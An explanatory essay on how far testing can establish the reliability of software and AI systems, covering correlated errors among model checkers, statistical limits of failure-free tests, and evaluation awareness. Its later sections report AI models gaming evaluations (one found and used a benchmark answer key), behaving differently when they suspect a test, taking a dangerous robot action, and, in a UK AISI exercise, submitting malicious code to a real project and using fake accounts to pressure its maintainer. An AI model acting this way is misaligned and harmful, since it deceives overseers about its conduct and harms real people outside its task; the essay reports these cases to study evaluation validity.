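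Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if programs with those individual failure rates had failed independently.

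Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Several students checked whether three radar points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that 180 degrees means a straight line just as zero does. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one small application, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than if the programs failed independently.

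In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

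Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that difference came from one very bad program, without which the single programs would have averaged 173. Nearly a third of the groups failed on some inputs, mostly because two members had made the same mistake. Voting therefore works well when only one program is wrong, but poorly when most of the programmers share a misunderstanding.

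### One model checking another

Companies now use language models to grade, filter and monitor the work of other models. This protects the companies only to the extent that the checking models detect the other models' errors.

Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In its tests, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that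 resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy.

Adding more checkers brings little improvement if they share the same blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes they were worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one, and the panel was barely more accurate than its best member. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

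In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could get those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about half as many shared failures as occurred. A company that measures how often two checkers fail together may therefore underestimate how often all of them do.

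A majority vote among models can miss the right answer even when some of them give it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

A common recommendation is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this achieves less than people expect. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

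p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Each checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of false claims | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% of false claims | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% of false claims | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% of false claims | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The error rates in the table are illustrative, but the correlations are ones the researchers measured, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With that method, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. In the table, using a more accurate checker helps more than using a less similar one.

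Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial check for shared mistakes that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A company can give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the invoice exceeds €2,000" and "the invoice does not exceed €2,000". If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about one of them. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

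Suppose the insurer has a second model read every invoice, and that it and the agent each misread one in a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same invoice about once in 100 days. With a correlation of 0.3, it would happen about three times a day. The second model would still expose at least seven of the agent's ten daily errors, which may well justify its cost. But agreement between the two would be much weaker evidence of a correct reading than it appears. The insurer could find out how much weaker only by having people check a sample of the invoices on which the models agree. A short program that adds up the items on each invoice would be a useful third check, because it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

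### Groups of agents

Agents that work together can also pass errors on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but about fourfold where a coordinator checked the results. Coordination improved performance by about 80% on financial analysis, which agents can divide into parallel pieces. On tasks with long sequences of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

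*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorted the failures of such systems into 14 kinds. In one example, a supervising agent told another to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent read in the instructions that the service required a phone number, but used the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. Each agent had information the other needed, and testing either one alone would not have included their conversation.

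Systems can also produce a joint effect without communicating. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of that agreement is justified, because some applicants were a poor match for the job. But if the models make the same mistake about an applicant, applying to another firm will not help her, and no firm would detect the problem by testing its own system.

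*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers and argues that engineers have to validate an agent's whole course of action in realistic conditions. An agent's behaviour depends on its plans, memory, tools and users, and it can act differently on different runs from the same starting point. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether test results remain valid as a system and its surroundings change, while 105 dealt mainly with behaviour. These counts don't show which methods prevent accidents.

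Component tests are still useful, and Mirto and colleagues consider them necessary. A simple component check, comparing the code on Knight Capital's eight servers, would have prevented the loss. A test of the whole system that included the unfolding of the legs would have caught the Mars lander's fault. Amazon's failure, however, required one program to be slow just as another was cleaning up, and engineers could run the whole system many times without encountering that combination.

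## How much a failure-free test shows

Engineers who have run a system many times without a failure can calculate how often it might still fail. The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to support a claim about reliability. Showing that failures are very rare would take more tests than anyone could run.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 tests all succeed with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. An engineer who sees 3,000 clean tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other rates, she sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

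n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds for small p, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Failures this rate would cause in 10,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 a day |
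| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 every 100 days |

Even if the insurer's agent reads all 3,000 test claims correctly, it could still make almost ten mistakes a day. If it made one mistake in the test, the insurer would need about 4,700 claims to reach the same conclusion. The insurer receives 3,000 claims in about seven hours, but someone has to work out the right answer for each, which takes 250 hours at five minutes a claim.

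The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, requires that the tests contain the same mix of inputs as later use, that people detect every failure, and that earlier runs do not affect later ones. An agent that remembers previous claims may violate the last condition. Ladkin also describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Tests with a normal signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

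### Failure rates too low to test

Designers of aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have aimed for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli calculated that such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

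The target may look extravagant, but it follows from the size of the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that one catastrophic failure per billion hours means a roughly 10% chance of at least one in 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also describe what a clean run shows to someone with no other knowledge of a system. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

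t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000.

Engineers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, so they might hope to predict high reliability from the trend. Littlewood and Strigini show how this trend flattens, using records from the debugging of a military-style command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated average time to next failure (seconds) | Running time divided by that average |
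|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, while the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each of them improves the program less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program to the one-in-a-billion target and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

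### Combining different kinds of evidence

Test results are rarely the only evidence. A company may also have a good record with similar products, a careful development process and a thorough analysis of the code. Littlewood and Strigini accept that all this should raise confidence, but they calculate that it does so only modestly. If a development method has met its reliability target in all n previous projects, and an assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is

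(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If all ten earlier projects met their targets, the new product has about a 92% chance of meeting its own. A long failure-free test improves on this, but not enough to close the gap of several powers of ten between what feasible tests can show and the target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

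Assessors faced this problem with the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. According to Littlewood, they had evidence from the development process, extensive tests and an unusually large analysis of the code. They judged that this evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands, but not the required 1 in 10,000. A second look at the plant's wider safety case showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

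Littlewood describes a combination that helps more, in which a complex main system has a backup simple enough to prove correct. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault, the two together fail at most about once in a million demands. This bound assumes that whether the backup has a fault is unrelated to the main system's failures, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently.

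Some complex systems turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using very many of them, and a company needs some grounds for trusting a system before using it that widely.

### Driverless miles

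*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied the 3/p rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

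Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

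Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three would be unlikely if the true average were above nine, so chance cannot explain the difference. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the American road safety regulator. Human crash records are incomplete. Waymo corrects the injury figures for this, using a national estimate that may not suit each city, but does not correct the serious-injury figures.

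The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Waymo's comparison groups them with serious injuries, and at the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would bring only about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would barely show, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate is lower. Waymo also kept changing its software over the years it took to accumulate those miles. Most importantly, it accumulated them by running a taxi service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that this evidence would not be available before release.

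### Rare behaviour in widely used models

A popular language model may answer more questions in a minute than its developer tried in testing. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million prompts. A developer who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers send a billion prompts a day, it will happen about 1,000 times daily.

Asking each test question only once hides part of the risk, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant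 model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To avoid collecting so many answers, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more readily, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe sampling model does. Suppose the sampling model gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, each 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers. Their method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.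 They tested it only on single exchanges with fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

The estimates also varied with the wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama's probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. With the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 28%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the probability for that rewording by a factor of about two million.

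Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst question in a large deployment will be. For each question in a small test, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Statistical theory suggests that the highest score among n questions rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

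s(n) ≈ A ln n + B

The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores and extend the line. This lets them forecast the score of the worst question in 100,000 from the increase between the worst in 100 and the worst in 1,000.

The tests mainly used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when 900 questions were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The average error was about 50-fold, so some errors must have been very large.

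The researchers extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

A related question is how often a randomly chosen input will make a model produce a particular output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using small models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for a text to trigger the output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The best existing alternative, which recombined patterns of internal activity, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually less biased, but they suggest that an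 auditor looking for catastrophic risks may still prefer one that overestimates.

### The mix of inputs

A failure rate is only meaningful for a particular operational profile, the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that a system meets in real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. Another who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7%. If the testers had reported separate results for cats and dogs, anyone could have worked this out:

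overall failure rate = Σ (share of inputs of type i) × (failure rate for type i)

The same formula shows how a change in the insurer's customers could affect the number of mistakes its agent makes. Suppose the agent misreads 0.1% of domestic invoices and 2% of foreign ones, and 5% of invoices are foreign. It then makes about 20 mistakes a day. If a new travel policy raises the foreign share to 20%, it makes 48 a day, even though the model has not changed.

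Engineers can adjust for such a change only if they have thought of the category and tested it. Wiesbrock proposes that they list the conditions a system will meet, with their probabilities and the connections between them, and draw test cases from the list. In Wiesbrock's example of automatic trains, the conditions include weather, signals and road crossings. Such a list would be much harder to write for everything people might type into a chatbot.

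A failure-free record can be misleading if just one combination of inputs is missing from it. Ladkin describes critical software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier might have records of millions of successful runs, none of which included that combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produced it would have repeated failures, even though all the other inputs matched the records exactly. Fraudsters will look for inputs that make the insurer's agent fail in this way. Even a perfectly representative test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

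### Updates and coverage

Evidence also loses value when the system changes. Littlewood recommends that assessors of safety-critical software treat a program as new after each repair and count only the failure-free operation since then. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and the earlier record provides no evidence about the new fault. The same caution applies to retraining a model, which can change weights throughout the network.

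The insurer can keep its 3,000 checked claims and run them through each new version of the agent. But if developers have used those claims to choose or adjust the new version, a failure-free result is weaker evidence about other claims. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take 300 days of claims without a failure. A company that replaces its model every three months could never show this by monitoring each version in use.

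Engineers often also measure coverage, the share of a program's instructions or branches that the tests have run. Low coverage is a useful warning in ordinary software, since a line that no test has run could contain any mistake. In most neural networks, however, every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test can run nearly all the code. Researchers have therefore proposed measures such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated.

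Wiesbrock accepts that these measures can point to systematic errors but argues that they do not show whether a system is fit for its use. A neuron may respond to several unrelated features, so activating it with a picture of hail damage does not test how it responds to a picture of a motorcycle. Coverage also does not reflect how often each input occurs, so a thousand strange pictures might activate every neuron without giving any estimate of the error rate on ordinary photographs.

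### Where modest reliability is enough

Many systems do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and testing can support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports tests of a control program at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One processor core could run and check 320 cases a second. At that speed per core, a 32-core computer would take under eight minutes to complete the 4.6 million tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million. A program that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same computer could test them all in less than four hours.

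Testing this fast requires a second program that can compute the right answers. The insurer could write one for its payment rules, but not for the agent, because a program that could read every invoice correctly would make the agent unnecessary. People have to check the agent's work, so the insurer can realistically test for error rates of about one in a thousand, not one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to depend on the system being extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety equipment. They add that a moderately dependable robot could make surgery safer where human surgeons often make mistakes.

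The insurer's €2,000 payment limit has a similar effect. Fewer than ten misread invoices a day would cost it less than €20,000 a day on average, and probably far less. But to be 95% confident that its agent would log in to another company's computers less than once a year, the insurer would need three years of claims without such a login, or about 11 million claims, all handled by the same version of the agent. Blocking the agent's access to outside login pages would be much quicker.

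## Whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

The 3/p rule lets us use tests without failures to support a claim about failures in use, but only if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. This assumption can fail because the inputs differ, the test measures something other than what matters, or the system responds to being tested. Running more of the same tests doesn't fix any of these problems.

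### Different inputs and wrong measures

Test inputs can differ from inputs in use in form as well as in frequency. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks for a robot. Each task paired an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the instruction was to empty leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover was bleach and the beaker held acid. In the simplest setting, the model read a description and wrote what a robot should do. In the most realistic one, it controlled a simulated robot arm one action at a time. The information that revealed the danger was available in every setting.

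The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the written cases and 47% of those with the simulated arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 80%. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase, while the other three, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable change. DeepSeek's model was as safe as OpenAI's in the written cases, so a developer who saw only those results could not have known which of the two would be dangerous with the simulated arm.

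A test can also score the wrong thing. If the insurer's testers count the share of invoices that the agent reads correctly, a one-cent error counts the same as reading €1,840 as €184.0. A new version could then make fewer mistakes and still cost customers more. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case involving BrowseComp, a test of how well models research difficult questions on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the questions came from this test, then found and used the answer key, so its correct answers were no longer evidence of research skill.

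### Volkswagen's emissions software

A system can respond to being tested even if it does no learning. American regulators used to measure a car's emissions mainly on rollers in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported on two Volkswagen diesels they had driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments fitted. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the rollers.

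In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency notified Volkswagen that its engine software used readings such as the car's speed and steering wheel position to detect an official test, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained software of this kind.

Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars and measured low emissions every time. Researchers exposed the problem by comparing the same cars inside and outside the laboratory, and the European Union has since added road tests to its approval process. Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written software that lowered emissions during the test, so investigators could look for the code responsible. A trained model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no such line of code.

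### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. The main question for testing is whether signs of a test change what the model does.

The most common way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning, the text that many current models write before they answer. Another model usually reads this text and marks passages that mention a possible test. This method misses any recognition that the model does not write down, and some companies give outsiders only summaries of the reasoning.

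Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a task was a test or real use, either after it finishes the task or by showing the transcript to a fresh copy. The answer shows whether the model can tell the difference, but not whether it noticed during the task.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite results from Anthropic, which found such activity in about 26% of the problems in a public programming test, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. But a pattern that seems to represent "this is a test" might also respond to something simpler, such as text that looks like an exam.

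These methods can give very different answers about the same model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Source of the transcripts | A separate copy, when asked, called it a test | Reasoning mentioned a test of the model's conduct | Reasoning considered how the work would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
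| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

On the programming test, the rate of evaluation awareness is 100%, 0% or 29% depending on the measure, so a figure means little unless the method is given. The separate copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

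To try to avoid suspicion, Alt placed one or two harmless chores before each dangerous task given to the robot-control models. Alt then checked the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Among the dangerous episodes with visible reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes, which required one answer, and in 6% of closed-loop episodes, in which it acted step by step. Most of the episodes with suspicion involved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of its others.

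That difference does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, because suspicion was more common in single-turn episodes, where the model only had to write an answer and behaved more safely. In one episode, suspicion seemed to do harm. The model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that the test required obedience, and poured bleach into acid.

Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour also rose after researchers subtracted an internal pattern linked to this awareness. OpenAI and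 Apollo also found that training a model not to act covertly made it more aware of its situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

### What a test result still supports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to state part of this gap as a number. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour when a task looks like a test, and P_D the rate when the same task looks like ordinary use. Then

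evaluation differential = P_T − P_D

A model's average score across test-like and realistic settings cannot show whether it behaves differently in the two. Suppose testers run two models equally often in each setting. One misbehaves in 10% of cases in both settings, while the other never misbehaves in the test-like setting but does so in 20% of cases in the realistic one. Both average 10%, and adding more runs would not change that. Testers have to score the two settings separately, using the same rules, to tell the models apart.

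A difference between the settings affects some claims more than others:

| Claim based on a test | If the model behaves differently in use |
|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | It still holds, because the model did it under the test conditions |
| "The model does this in 5% of cases" | The figure no longer applies to use, though it may still give an upper or lower limit |
| "The model does this in fewer than 10% of cases" | It may be false in use even though the test supported it |

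Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the last row with a model that schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests an evaluation differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%.

The −20 is hard to find because testers need a setting that the model treats as ordinary use. If they could reliably build one, they could have used it for the original test. Some tasks, such as competition problems, have no ordinary version. Vishwarupe and colleagues would then classify the claim as undetermined, which at least prevents a company from presenting a test score as a forecast.

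### The British institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had to interpret such conduct after one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI detected the activity through unusual data transfers.

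Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access to test whether the model would have stopped if it had understood the situation. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

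When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

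The researchers then built 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks were:

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
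| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they considered much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, and when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test only 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. Even if the 300 clean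 runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above 1% only for situations that the model treats like these exercises.

GPT-5.5's clean record has a different weakness, because the model may have lacked the skill to attack rather than the willingness. Its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, and OpenAI's more capable successor models attacked more often.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes the people it meets are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought they were real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which may have contributed to its high attack rate. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised task, the opposite of the ranking in the institute's exercises. It is hard to say which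 ranking would hold in use without knowing how each model interpreted each set of tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said this about a real person, the maintainer of a project, often for poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI program because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants too. OpenAI found that models expressed a belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, so a harmful action based on this belief could also happen outside a test.

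### Tests closer to real use

One way to address these problems is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next answer, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers served as a forecast, which the researchers checked after release by running the same grader on real conversations.

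This made the tests much harder to distinguish from real use. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it had selected because earlier models had handled them badly. In the 13 comparable cases where misbehaviour changed by at least half between versions, the new method predicted the direction of change in 12 and the usual prompts in 7.

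However, the method did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, though it was more accurate for eight of the 11 that changed most. Its largest error was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce.

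Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files, accounts and other things outside the conversation. The researchers had another model make up the result of each action. At first, a model that compared these simulations with real records could usually tell them apart. After the researchers gave the simulator copies of the relevant code, past results and read-only access to some services, the comparing model's accuracy was close to chance.

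Outside testers also have less data to work with, because companies usually cannot share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Forecasts this accurate could be enough to identify a common problem, but old chats will contain few examples of how people use models' new abilities.

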